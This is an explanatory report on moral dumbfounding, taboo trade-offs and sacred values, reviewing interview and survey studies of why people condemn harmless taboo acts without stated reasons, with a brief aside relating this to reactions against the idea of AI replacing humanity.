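# Moral Dumbfounding and Taboo Thinking: Why Unsettling Ideas, Including Human Replacement by AI, Meet Disgust Rather Than Argument

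## What moral dumbfounding, taboos and sacred values are

Moral dumbfounding occurs when a person keeps a moral judgement but cannot give a reason that supports it. Psychologists have studied it since about 2000, mostly by telling people short stories about broken taboos and asking them to defend their judgements. Related research covers sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money, and the anger that follows when somebody proposes such a trade. Both concern people who reject an idea outright and offer little or no argument against it.

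In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, are college students on holiday in France. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide to have sex to see what it would be like. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. The psychologist Haidt (2001) reports in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* that most people immediately say this was wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will suffer emotionally, although in the story neither does. Many end up saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

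In this report, a harm-free story is a test story in which someone commits a taboo act but, by the researchers' design, nobody is harmed. An unsupported declaration is an answer, such as "it's just wrong", that a person gives instead of a reason.

The term "moral dumbfounding" comes from a Lund University departmental report, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*, which described the first interviews on the phenomenon. Their definition, as quoted on the teaching page *Moral Dumbfounding*, is "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". Both adjectives matter, because somebody who digs in and feels no need to explain is stubborn but not puzzled, whereas the people Haidt describes stutter, laugh and express surprise that they can't find an argument. The words "without supporting reasons" are harder to interpret. Royzman, Kim and Leeman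 (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, read them strictly. For them, a true case would be a person who firmly condemns an act that she had no prior moral reason to dislike, not just one who loses an argument with an interviewer.

### Where a moral judgement comes from

When Haidt wrote, the leading theory in moral psychology was Lawrence Kohlberg's rationalist theory, which held that people reach moral judgements by reasoning. Kohlberg gave children and adults moral dilemmas. In the most famous, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop for a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared more about people's arguments than their answers, and he found six levels of increasingly sophisticated argument, starting with fear of punishment. He accepted that reasoning takes feelings into account, but held that "the moral force in personality is cognitive".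 A rationalist would therefore expect people who hear about Julie and Mark to check for harm, unfairness and violated rights, and to acquit the siblings if they find none, but most people do not acquit them.

Haidt's alternative is the social intuitionist model, on which moral judgements come from quick intuitions and reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. He defines a moral intuition as a judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort, and the person doing it is aware of at least some of its steps. Haidt counts intuition as a kind of thought too, so he rejects the idea that the contrast is between emotion and thought. He says people reason more like lawyers defending a client than like the truth-seeking judges they believe themselves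 to be.

The model has six links:

1. Intuitive judgement: a person hears of an act, and a verdict appears without effort.
2. Post-hoc reasoning: the person then searches for arguments that support the verdict.
3. Reasoned persuasion: the person puts those arguments to somebody else. They work, when they work, by setting off a new intuition in the listener and not by their logical force.
4. Social persuasion: the bare fact that friends or allies have judged the act one way pulls a person's own judgement along, with no argument at all.
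5. Reasoned judgement: a person reasons to a conclusion against the first intuition. Haidt thinks this rare and expects it mainly where the intuition is weak. Where it is strong, the person may voice the reasoned view while the old one lives on underneath.
6. Private reflection: while thinking the matter over, often by imagining somebody else's position, a person comes upon a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

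Haidt puts most moral life in the first four links. Other people's reasons therefore have a good deal of power in his model, which summaries tend to omit. Suppose a friend tells you how badly Robert has treated her. If you like her and don't know Robert, you will probably take her side without further thought. If Robert is also your friend, the two of you will argue, each trying to get the other to *see* what he did in a better or worse light. Haidt expects some convergence if one of you began without a strong feeling, but little or none if you both began with one, as in most arguments about abortion, where debate can push the sides further apart. He also thinks words are most effective before a conflict has begun. His example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which relied more on images and metaphors than on deduction to make white Americans see segregation as unjust.

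Supporters of Haidt's account and of Kohlberg's can interpret the same data differently. Elliot Turiel, a psychologist in the rationalist tradition, and his colleagues had found that people who condemned acts such as abortion or incest also tended to believe that those acts did harm, while people who saw nothing wrong in them generally cited no harm. Turiel took the belief to explain the judgement. Haidt answers that the correlation fits the opposite explanation equally well, in which people feel that abortion is wrong and then come to believe that life begins at conception because the belief supports the feeling. He cites an older experiment by Nisbett and Schachter to show that people can be mistaken about their own reasons. The experimenters gave electric shocks to volunteers, some of whom had first taken a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and butterflies in the stomach.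 Those who had taken the pill put up with four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt, but only a quarter of them said so when asked. The rest made up other explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks.

That experiment was about electricity, not morals. Haidt acknowledges that much of his evidence comes from outside moral judgement, so he presents the model as a plausible alternative rather than established fact. He also limits the model to describing how people judge. He treats whether they should trust their intuitions as a separate question, and cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on the bad, sometimes disastrous, public policies that moral intuitions can produce.

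The most important objection here is that intuitions can themselves come from reasoning. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argue that earlier reasoning shapes fast, automatic intuitions, and that people outside the laboratory actively reason about their real dilemmas. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, likewise suggests that some automatic judgements are old reasoning that has become habit. A woman who worked out at twenty why bribery is wrong may at fifty instantly feel that it is, because of that earlier reasoning. In *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, Haidt replied to other critics that they had attacked a stripped-down version of his model with no role for reasoning. His model does include reasoning, but links five and six concern reasoning about the case at hand, whereas the woman reasoned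 about bribery thirty years earlier.

### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

Dumbfounding research starts with forbidden acts, while research on sacred values starts with forbidden comparisons. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary values or trade it for them. Most parents hold their children's lives sacred in this sense. Sacred values need not be religious; racial equality is sacred to many liberals, and individual autonomy to many libertarians. Some psychologists, including Baron, write of "protected values", which Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues treat as a similar idea. The definition concerns what people profess, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that an economist might well find that the same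 people's choices place a finite value on what they call priceless.

Choices then fall into three classes. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when a household pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as when a citizen sells her vote. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a man's father is dying in one city while his small daughter is in hospital in another, and he can be with only one of them. The tragic choice is painful, but nobody thinks worse of the man for having to make it. If the citizen asks what her vote would fetch, however, most of her neighbours will think she has done something wrong, even if she never sells it.

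Tetlock and colleagues call the neighbours' reaction moral outrage: anger, a harsh view of the offender's character, and a wish to punish. They call a second reaction moral cleansing, in which people who have merely encountered such a thought feel tainted by it and do something to reaffirm the value. Their experiments found signs of both. The word "taboo" may imply more than these two reactions. In a passage that the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* quotes, Tetlock treats it as a question for research whether these trade-offs are taboo in the original Polynesian sense. That would require both an unreasoning aversion that hardly ever changes and the contamination of anyone associated with a breach.

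### Why the wrong kind of exchange gives offence

It is easy to suppose that people balk at pricing a friendship because the sum is too hard. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, grant that some comparisons are merely hard, but they think that something else is going on in the cases that cause offence. Their explanation builds on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational theory, on which people everywhere organise their dealings with one another by combining four basic kinds of relationship. Each permits some comparisons and makes nonsense of others. The same dinner can fall under any of them:

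| Kind of relationship | What people may compare | A dinner under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Communal Sharing | Only who belongs and who does not | Thanksgiving at a mother's table: her son thanks her with a hug |
| Authority Ranking | Who stands above whom | A state dinner: the guest neither pays nor invites the president back |
| Equality Matching | Differences, which people even out by taking turns | Dinner at a colleague's home: the guest owes a dinner in return |
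| Market Pricing | Ratios, such as prices and wages | A restaurant: the guest pays the bill |

If the son asks his mother for the bill, she will take it as a joke in poor taste. If he insists, she will be hurt, because offering to pay treats her as if she ran a restaurant. Fiske and Tetlock's central idea is that proposing an exchange also proposes a view of the relationship, and some relationships cannot survive being seen in certain ways. They summarize this as "to compare is to destroy". Philosophers call two values constitutively incommensurable when putting them on one scale in itself damages one of them. For example, a man who calculates what his friendship is worth in salary shows that he is a poor friend, whatever figure he reaches.

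Their car-pool example shows that people can object to a trade-off even when they are able to calculate it. Four people take turns driving one another to work. A newcomer with a Mercedes offers to join, but proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because her car is quieter and more comfortable. The others would find this rather offensive, even though people put a value on comfort whenever they buy a car. The difference is that buying a car falls under Market Pricing and a car pool under Equality Matching, in which every turn counts equally.

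On this theory, how offensive a proposal is should depend on how far it moves through the table and in which direction. Offering money for something that belongs to Communal Sharing, such as a kidney or sex, is the longest move and the most offensive. Moves the other way are milder and may even seem kind, which would explain why people can buy a birthday present to give but cannot decently sell one they have received. Fiske and Tetlock offer this ordering as a general tendency with cultural exceptions, and in 1997 they supported it with little more than pilot data and well-chosen examples. Cultures differ over which things fall under which rules. In parts of nineteenth-century West Africa, a man could respectably discuss how many brass rods to give for a wife, but putting a price on a millet field would have been absurd. The Moose of what is now Burkina Faso, struck by how much their French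 colonisers bought and sold, told a story that French parents give their grown children an itemised bill for their upbringing.

People make such trade-offs all the time. A lawyer who stays at the office past midnight on his wedding anniversary has weighed his marriage against his career, though he would probably avoid saying so.

### Having no reason, being unable to state one, and refusing to discuss it

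An interviewer who hears "it's just wrong" has learned less than it seems, because people in quite different states of mind give that answer.

Some people may be dumbfounded in the strict sense, which means they have no reason for their judgment. The act repels them, and they would find nothing else against it however long and honestly they searched.

Others may have a reason that they cannot state, just as native speakers hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but can rarely name the rule. The mother at Thanksgiving probably couldn't recite the principles of Communal Sharing, but if Fiske and Tetlock are right, her son has broken one. Pizarro and Bloom's point about earlier reasoning suggests that some people once had an argument and have forgotten it. Haidt's model can accommodate all these people, since he counts only conscious reasoning as reasoning. But a judgement can have support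 even if no conscious reasoning produced it, which the story of Julie and Mark makes easy to overlook.

Other people refuse to discuss the matter. A father who is asked how much money he would take for his daughter will get angry and want the conversation to end, rather than stutter, laugh and search for an answer. Tetlock and colleagues argue that a blanket refusal even to consider certain thoughts, which looks like obstinacy to an economist, can be a principled defence of the value. The father may have an excellent reason, that haggling over his daughter would already betray her, and he may be able to explain it to someone who isn't making him an offer. He may not find the choice difficult, either. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that sacred values can make decisions easier because they rule out some options before any weighing starts.

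The distinction matters for successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Someone who recoils from that proposal without arguing could be in any of these positions. Her silence would count against her view only if she had no reason for holding it, rather than a reason she couldn't yet put into words or a belief that nobody should be weighing humanity's survival.

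## Studies that count how often people run out of reasons

Psychologists first came across such answers while studying something else. In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cutting up the national flag to clean a bathroom, or eating the family dog after a car had killed it. *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, a doctoral thesis on dumbfounding (McHugh, 2018), quotes two of the replies, "Because it's wrong to eat your dog" and "Because you're not supposed to cut up the flag". Both repeat the verdict instead of giving a reason for it. Researchers have to press people who answer this way to find out whether they have any other reasons.

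### The original interviews

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy ran the first study designed to do that, and described it in the Lund report of 2000, *Moral dumbfounding*. The final sample was thirty people, and no journal ever published the results. The study had five tasks:

- **Heinz:** Kohlberg's dilemma about the stolen drug.
- **Incest:** the story of Julie and Mark.
- **Cannibal:** Jennifer works in a medical school's pathology lab. She takes home a piece of flesh from a body donated for research, cooks it and eats it.
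- **Roach:** the experimenter asks the participant to drink from a glass of juice, then dips a sterilised cockroach in it and asks again.
- **Soul:** the experimenter offers the participant two dollars to sign a paper selling him her soul, and then rip it up. A note on the paper says that it is not a binding contract.

The interviewer asked whether the act in each story was wrong, and in the Roach and Soul tasks he asked the participant to perform the act. He then argued against whatever answer he got. After each task the participant filled in a questionnaire about how confused, irritated and confident she felt, and how far her judgement rested on reasoning or on a gut feeling. The researchers filmed the discussions and coded how soon the first argument came, how often people dropped an argument, reached a dead end, said "I don't know" or made an unsupported declaration, and how much they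 laughed, pulled doubtful faces or fiddled with a pen.

The clearest evidence came from participants who said outright that they were stuck. The lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding* quote the counts as two for Heinz, 11 for Cannibal, 13 for Soul and 23 for Incest. The researchers described these participants as people who "could not find the words to explain themselves", but that description would also fit people who have a reason and can't state it.

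Heinz serves as the control, because an interviewer who contradicts everything will fluster some people into saying "I don't know" whatever the subject. Two people got stuck on Heinz and 23 on Incest, which suggests that something about the Incest story adds to the effect. The researchers had predicted this difference. They expected Heinz to encourage analytical reasoning, and a harm-free story to prompt a quick verdict and then rule out the arguments from harm that Western participants usually make. The study's result is the gap between the stories. The figure of 23 means little by itself, because a gentler or harsher interviewer might have produced a different one.

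McHugh finds the comparison flawed because most participants thought Heinz did nothing wrong, while most condemned the siblings and Jennifer. The interviewer was therefore asking people to defend an approval in one case and a condemnation in the others, and condemnations may be harder to defend. He also points out that the report lists many signs of dumbfounding without settling on one, so it doesn't give the number of people who were dumbfounded.

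The Soul task raises a different problem, because it shows that people evidently run out of reasons outside moral judgement too. Signing a worthless piece of paper and tearing it up wrongs nobody, and the researchers classed the task as non-moral, yet 13 people could not explain their position on it.

Not everyone finds it uncomfortable to run out of reasons. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some participants were clearly puzzled and a bit flustered, but that others said with complete poise that they couldn't explain it and it was just wrong. Scott Murphy, the student who ran the experiment, called these people "comfortably dumbfounded". The original definition of dumbfounding requires puzzlement, so it would exclude them.

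### Repeating the interviews

The first attempt to repeat the study in a published journal article came seventeen years later, in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017). The researchers began with face-to-face interviews, then tried three versions of a computer task. They dropped puzzlement from the definition, reasoning that it follows from noticing that one has no reasons. Instead, they counted how often people admitted to having no reason, and how often people made an unsupported declaration and added nothing when the interviewer questioned it. McHugh's thesis reports the interviews in detail.

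The interviewer spoke to 31 students and alumni of two institutions in Limerick. Trolley replaced Roach and Soul. In Trolley, Paul pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. To deal with the flaw in the Heinz comparison, the researchers added a line in which the druggist has Heinz arrested and charged, and asked people about the druggist. With this change, participants would mostly be defending a condemnation in every story.

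They also had to change Cannibal. In the original, people had donated their bodies for research, and participants in the pilot objected that eating a body isn't research, which is a good reason to condemn Jennifer. The researchers removed this reason by rewriting the story so that the donors had left their bodies for the lab's general use and staff could dispose of leftover pieces as they saw fit. The number of people who run out of reasons therefore depends partly on how many reasons the story has already ruled out.

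Of the 31 participants, 22 gave a dumbfounded answer to at least one story. Eighteen did so on Incest, 11 on Cannibal, 3 on Trolley and none on Heinz, so the gap between the harm-free stories and the others remained after the correction. In the Incest interviews, five people accepted the siblings' behaviour at the start and 11 did by the end, so the interviewer's arguments changed some minds. Of the 20 who still condemned it, only two had given anything the researchers counted as a reason.

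People who gave dumbfounded answers also laughed more than twice as often as people who gave reasons, smiled for about twice as much of the discussion (32% against 16%), and were silent for longer. This was true both of people who admitted to having no reason and of those who kept repeating that the act was wrong, so McHugh treats the two answers as signs of the same state. The evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because McHugh coded the videos himself, though with a codebook he had discussed with others, and because the tests treat 91 answers from 31 people as if each came from a different person. People might also laugh because they are embarrassed to discuss incest with a stranger.

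At some point, 23 of the 31 participants made an unsupported declaration and then gave a reason. Without the follow-up question, the interviewer would have stopped at "it's just wrong" and counted all 23 as dumbfounded.

### Counting without an interviewer

Because interviews are slow and participants may give in to an interviewer out of politeness, the researchers moved the task to a computer for their second study. The 72 students read the same four stories and counter-arguments, then saw what the researchers call the critical slide. For Incest, the question was how there could be anything wrong with behaviour that had harmed nobody. Students could answer that there is nothing wrong, that incest is just wrong, or that it is wrong and they can give a valid reason.

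This version produced far too many dumbfounded answers. All but four of the 72 students chose "just wrong" at least once, and 45 chose it for Heinz, which had produced no dumbfounded answers in the interviews. The rate of dumbfounded answers also no longer differed significantly between stories. McHugh concludes that the question was probably not an accurate measure. Listing "just wrong" as an option made it seem like an acceptable answer, and choosing it was the quickest way to the next screen.

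For the last two studies, the researchers replaced that option with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". This is harder to choose casually because it means admitting failure. The rate fell to 20% of answers among students (Study 3a) and 16% among people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks (Study 3b). But some participants who claimed to have a valid reason then typed something like "because it's incest". When the researchers counted these answers too, the rates rose to 32% and 24%.

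Which pair of figures is right depends on whether "because it's incest" counts as a reason. McHugh and colleagues first treated it as a tautology, but Royzman and colleagues regard such answers as appeals to a moral norm, and a person who believes in a norm against incest has given a reason for condemning the act. Anyone who quotes a rate of dumbfounding also has to specify what was counted and by which measure, because the Limerick interviews yield quite different figures. People admitted to having no reason in 17% of the discussions and fell back on unsupported declarations in another 9%, about a quarter altogether. Counted by person, 71% were dumbfounded at least once, and 58% were on the Incest story alone.

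The teaching page *Moral Dumbfounding* accepts that the phenomenon probably occurs but is not convinced that the computer studies worked at all, since participants may have rushed through them. That worry is reasonable, because someone who clicks at random on a slide with three options will pick the dumbfounded one a third of the time.

### Taking away people's attention

If people search for reasons after they have judged, distracting them should make the search harder without changing the judgement. Psychologists create this distraction, called cognitive load, by giving participants a second task that occupies part of their attention. Haidt and Björklund mentioned in 2008 that they had tried this in a second study, which the 2000 manuscript does not report. They reported that load increased dumbfounding but did not change people's judgements or make people easier to persuade.

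McHugh tried to confirm this in seven experiments in his thesis, four with cognitive load and three meant to make reasons easier to find, but he describes the evidence from all seven as weak. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,686 people and predictions recorded in advance. The researchers predicted that people under load would give fewer reasons, and would either be dumbfounded or change their judgement. Participants under load did give fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but they did not change their judgements.

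This result supports the social intuitionist model. According to the teaching page, however, the researchers found no evidence either way for the Incest story, which most of the literature relies on. They suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect there.

Even a clear effect on every story would have two possible explanations. Distracted people may be worse at inventing reasons that played no part in their judgement, or worse at recalling and wording reasons that did. A doctor who has to keep a running count while explaining her diagnosis will explain it badly and won't change it, but that doesn't show she made it without reasons.

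### China, India and the Middle East

Until 2023 researchers had studied dumbfounding only in Western samples. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the computer task to three new groups. In China, 42 students at Luoyang Normal University responded to all four stories in Chinese, and another 123 responded to Cannibal alone. In India, 181 people took part in English. The third sample, of 253 people, came mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, with the largest groups from Sudan, Lebanon and Syria. For this sample the researchers replaced Incest and Cannibal with two stories they thought less likely to offend: Promise, about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and Dog, about the family that eats its pet.

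This time the researchers counted only people who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half of the Chinese students who read all four stories chose it at least once, as did 49% of the Indian participants and 39% of the third sample. In the Chinese group that read only Cannibal, 38% chose it. The paper reports that 256 of 513 participants, almost half, gave a dumbfounded answer, but its four groups add up to 599 people, which makes the share 43%.

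The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. Each figure is the percentage of participants who gave a dumbfounded answer to that story.

| Study | What counted | Heinz | Trolley | Incest | Cannibal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original interviews, 30 people | Said they could not explain | 7 | not used | 77 | 37 |
| Limerick interviews, 31 people | Admitted having no reason, or only repeated the verdict | 0 | 10 | 58 | 35 |
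| Limerick computer task, 72 people | Chose or typed "just wrong" | 63 | 64 | 75 | 64 |
| China, 42 people | Chose "can't think of a reason" | 19 | 21 | 17 | 31 |
| China, 123 people | Same | not used | not used | not used | 38 |
| India, 181 people | Same | 11 | 26 | 18 | 24 |
| Mostly Middle East and North Africa, 253 people | Same | 12 | 19 | not used (Promise: 9) | not used (Dog: 16) |

The figures in the last row are slightly low, because some people skipped stories and the researchers still counted them in the total.

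McHugh and colleagues take the results as evidence that dumbfounding exists outside the West, because every rate is significantly greater than zero. A few careless clicks would be enough to produce such a rate. The samples are also narrower than the names of the regions suggest. The participants were students, graduates or people whom students had recruited, and those in the third sample probably no longer lived in the countries they came from. It seems safe to say that some educated people in these countries will choose the dumbfounded answer when a survey offers it. The figures can't be used to rank cultures, partly because the stories and the language of the survey differed between samples.

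The lower rows no longer show the contrast on which the original study depended. In the interviews, people got stuck on harm-free stories and hardly ever on the others. In China, the rates of dumbfounding for the four stories did not differ significantly. In India, Heinz produced the fewest dumbfounded answers, but Trolley produced the most, and the division into harm-free stories and reasoning stories did not predict the rates. Leaving out participants who saw nothing wrong in the act, and so had no judgement to defend, makes the difference even clearer. Among people who condemned the siblings, 18 out of 20 were dumbfounded in the Limerick interviews, compared with about three in ten in both China and India.

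The researchers' theory allows for this. They propose that moral judgement is a kind of categorisation, which people learn by repeatedly treating things as wrong, often without anyone mentioning why. People seldom discuss taboo acts, so they get plenty of practice at condemning them but little at explaining why. McHugh and colleagues give the example of a Scottish Parliament committee that considered a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in January 2016. The committee rejected the petition in less than a minute, without discussing its arguments. On this theory, people in any country can be dumbfounded by anything they have learned to classify without discussion, even if it is harmful. The theory fits the new results, but it would also have fitted many other patterns. The committee is also an odd example, because nobody asked its members for their reasons and they may have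 had some.

The Trolley scenario, in which Paul kills a man by pushing him off a bridge, poses a harder problem for the measure itself. The man's death is an obvious reason to condemn the act, yet 47 of the 181 Indian participants said it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. They are unlikely to have overlooked the death, and probably meant that they had no answer left, because the survey had just presented three counter-arguments to the reasons people usually give.

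McHugh and colleagues consider a version of this worry, that people might choose the dumbfounded answer when they have reasons but lack confidence in them. They reply that someone whose first reasons have failed can find others or change her mind, and that if she does neither, she is maintaining a judgement she admits she cannot support. They add that people dislike admitting this, so the measure is more likely to undercount dumbfounding than to overcount it. These are fair points about what the person has conceded. But losing an argument about a killing doesn't show that someone condemned it for no reason, and the same could be true of some people who chose the dumbfounded answer about Julie and Mark. The counts show that people in several countries say they have run out of reasons, and that they say so most readily in the interview when the subject is incest. The counts can't distinguish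 people who never had a reason from those who had one but couldn't defend it against the researchers' prepared objections.

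## Experiments that test whether people had reasons after all

To tell these two groups apart, researchers have to find out what people believe about the story as well as what they can defend in an argument. Royzman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Cassie, who eats only dolphin-free tuna. Her officemate Bernie gives her a can without that label and explains that it is still dolphin-free, because it contains skipjack, which dolphins don't swim with. Cassie follows the explanation and still refuses the can. She may doubt Bernie's research or have a rule against accepting gifts from colleagues. Bernie could fairly call her unreasonable only if dolphins were her sole concern and she believed everything he had told her.

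Royzman and colleagues think that most people who condemn Julie and Mark resemble a Cassie with unspoken doubts. For one thing, these people don't believe the story. Readers bring their knowledge of the world to fiction and find it hard to set aside, even when asked. In an older experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read case histories suggesting that a taste for risk makes people better, or worse, firefighters. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but most still judged as if the link were real. If people keep a belief they formed during an experiment even after it is discredited, they are unlikely to give up the belief that incest wrecks families because of a line in a story.

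People may also hold norms that don't depend on harm. A harm-free story removes someone's reasons for condemning an act only if they think nothing else can make it wrong. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson also pointed out that several traditions in ethics would condemn the siblings on other grounds, such as breaking a rule or behaving recklessly.

The interview then discourages people from mentioning either kind of reason. When the interviewer answers every mention of harm by repeating that no harm was done, the interviewer seems to be asking the participant to stop mentioning it. The participant would feel slow or rude if she kept bringing it up, so she says she has no reason, meaning none that the interviewer will accept.

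### Whether people believe the story

Royzman and colleagues began by asking 24 undergraduates how believable they found four claims about the siblings, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but 37 to the claim that they would never have sex again, 25 to the claim that the act would not damage their relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one claim at 40 or below, and 16 of the 24 rated at least one at 10 or below.

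Some of these students were not contradicting the story. It ends with the siblings feeling closer and doesn't describe how they will feel when one of them marries, so a student who expects trouble later is filling a gap. This weakens the claim that the story is harm-free, because the text doesn't rule out the harm that readers find most likely.

But people can reason from a premise they find far-fetched, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can follow a ghost story. Haidt could also reply that the interviewer's arguments were meant to remove these doubts, so participants in the next study heard the arguments before answering the question about belief.

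### People who looked dumbfounded and took it back

An interviewer read the story to 28 students one at a time, with an added line that the siblings had no regrets. Students who condemned the act chose their reasons from a list of five. Two concerned harm that would happen, two harm that could have happened, and one inbreeding. Students could also add their own reasons or choose a sixth option, which began "I don't have a strong reason at this point" and added that the act just felt wrong. The interviewer then recited the case for the siblings, ending with the assurance that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for verdicts and reasons again.

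None of the 21 students who condemned the siblings changed their minds, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen chose the sixth option at some point, and some frowned or said they were confused. By the outward signs that Haidt's team had recorded, most of these students were dumbfounded.

The interviewer then asked the 21 participants whether they could believe that the act would do no harm. Although they had stopped mentioning harm, none could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that it would leave the relationship undamaged.

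Reasons unrelated to harm disappeared in the same way. Ten students had added a reason of their own, always about moral rules. Six of them began with unsupported declarations such as "It's immoral", but when the interviewer asked for more, all six explained that the siblings had committed incest, which breaks a moral rule. Seven of the ten later chose the sixth option, although an assurance about harm does not answer an objection to incest itself.

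At the end, the interviewer pointed out to 17 students that they had withdrawn their reasons about harm while still expecting harm. All 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Six couldn't explain why they had, and most of the rest said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. Royzman and colleagues compare the admission of having no reason to a false confession, obtained by a psychologist instead of a detective.

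The study shows that an interview can produce the signs of dumbfounding in people who have a reason and know it, but not that all of Haidt's participants were in this position. Someone who admits to having no *strong* reason has conceded less than someone who admits to having none. The list also suggested reasons some students might not have thought of. And the students took back their admissions when an interviewer confronted them with an inconsistency, which is also a form of pressure.

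### From 36 people to one

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count only people who fully met the original definition of dumbfounding. They spread the questions over several weeks so that students would be less likely to invent beliefs to fit a verdict they had just given. In the first survey, 53 students read the story and said whether the act was OK. Four weeks later, they chose between the view that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if somebody gets hurt and the view that it is wrong even if nobody does. They then reread the story and said whether they could believe that the act would leave the relationship undamaged and have no bad consequences.

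A student counted as having no supporting reason only if she believed both claims about harm and thought it acceptable to break a norm when doing so harms no one. The researchers interviewed the students who met these conditions but had still condemned the siblings. The table starts with everyone who condemned the act and removes people one step at a time.

| Step | People removed | People left |
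|---|---|---|
| Said in the first survey that the act was not OK | – | 36 |
| Could not believe that the act would do no harm | 31 or 32 | 4 or 5 |
| Held that breaking a norm is wrong even without harm | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Explained in the interview that he had only been reporting the prevailing norm | 1 | 3 |
| Decided in the interview that the act was OK after all | 1 | 2 |
| Decided in the interview that harmless breaches of norms can be wrong | 1 | 1 |

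Royzman and colleagues report only the combined result of the two exclusions, for belief and for norms, but the split can be worked out from their published correlations. These imply that 31 of the 36 participants expected bad consequences, so disbelief in the story is almost enough by itself to reduce the 36 to four.

The one man left at the end admitted that his answers conflicted and did not, or could not, change any of them. Royzman and colleagues report a rate of one in 53, or 1.9%, which they say does not differ significantly from zero. The significance test adds little, because one real case is enough to show that dumbfounding exists, and one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%.

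The comparison between groups is more informative. Fourteen of the 53 students neither expected harm nor held the stricter view of norms, and four of them (29%) condemned the siblings. Of the 39 who had at least one of these reasons, 32 (82%) condemned them. A rationalist would expect a difference of this kind. But seven of the 17 students who approved of the act also had at least one of these reasons, so having a reason to condemn it evidently did not compel people to do so.

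It is also unclear whether the students condemned the act because they expected harm. Work by Gray, Schein and Ward suggests that when people think an act is wrong, they quickly and automatically infer that it does harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their interviews, but argue that the beliefs were sincere wherever they came from, and that a person who sincerely expects harm has a reason. In support, they found that students' beliefs about harm were not significantly related to a wish to make a good impression or to a preference for consistency. The four-week gap does less to rule out Haidt's explanation, because the students reread the story just before answering. If it revolted them the first time, it probably did again, and the revulsion could have shaped their expectations of harm.

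### Acts that could have done harm

Someone can believe the whole story and still object that the siblings took a terrible risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare them to a drunk driver who gets home safely. People condemn the driver for what could have happened, so pointing out that nobody got hurt does not answer their objection. Like the driver, Julie and Mark did not know in advance that no harm would result. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, 12 of the 21 students chose the most popular reason on the list, that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally.

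Stanley and colleagues tested the idea with American MTurk workers. They made Julie and Mark first cousins to keep nearly everyone from choosing the harshest rating. In the first experiment, 238 people rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The two ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer, who eats human flesh from the lab. (A correlation of 1 would mean that either rating predicted the other perfectly.) Two further experiments, with 205 and 200 people, produced the same result for these stories and four new ones, including one about a hiker who has sex with a dead coyote. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63.

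These experiments also measured emotions, and in five of the six stories, ratings of wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust than with risk. In the story about the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Since all three ratings rise and fall together, the correlations can't show which produces the others.

The last experiment therefore manipulated one of them. The researchers randomly assigned each of 636 people to one of the two stories and one of two lists. One list gave three ways the act could have done harm. For the cousins, the contraception could have failed, the relationship could have suffered, or friends and family could have found out. The other list gave three neutral changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. All participants then rated the act.

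| Story | Average wrongness after the neutral list | Average wrongness after the list of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark, as cousins | 4.57 | 5.04 |
| Jennifer | 6.11 | 6.46 |

Both differences are small but statistically significant, though the one for the cousins only barely (p = 0.04). People who think about possible harms judge the acts a little more severely, so at least some of them are responding to a reason. Some of the effect may occur because the experimenters could seem to disapprove when they list what might have gone wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original condemnation rests on risk. People who read the neutral list about Jennifer still rated her act 6.11 out of 7, either because they had already thought of the risks or because something else bothered them.

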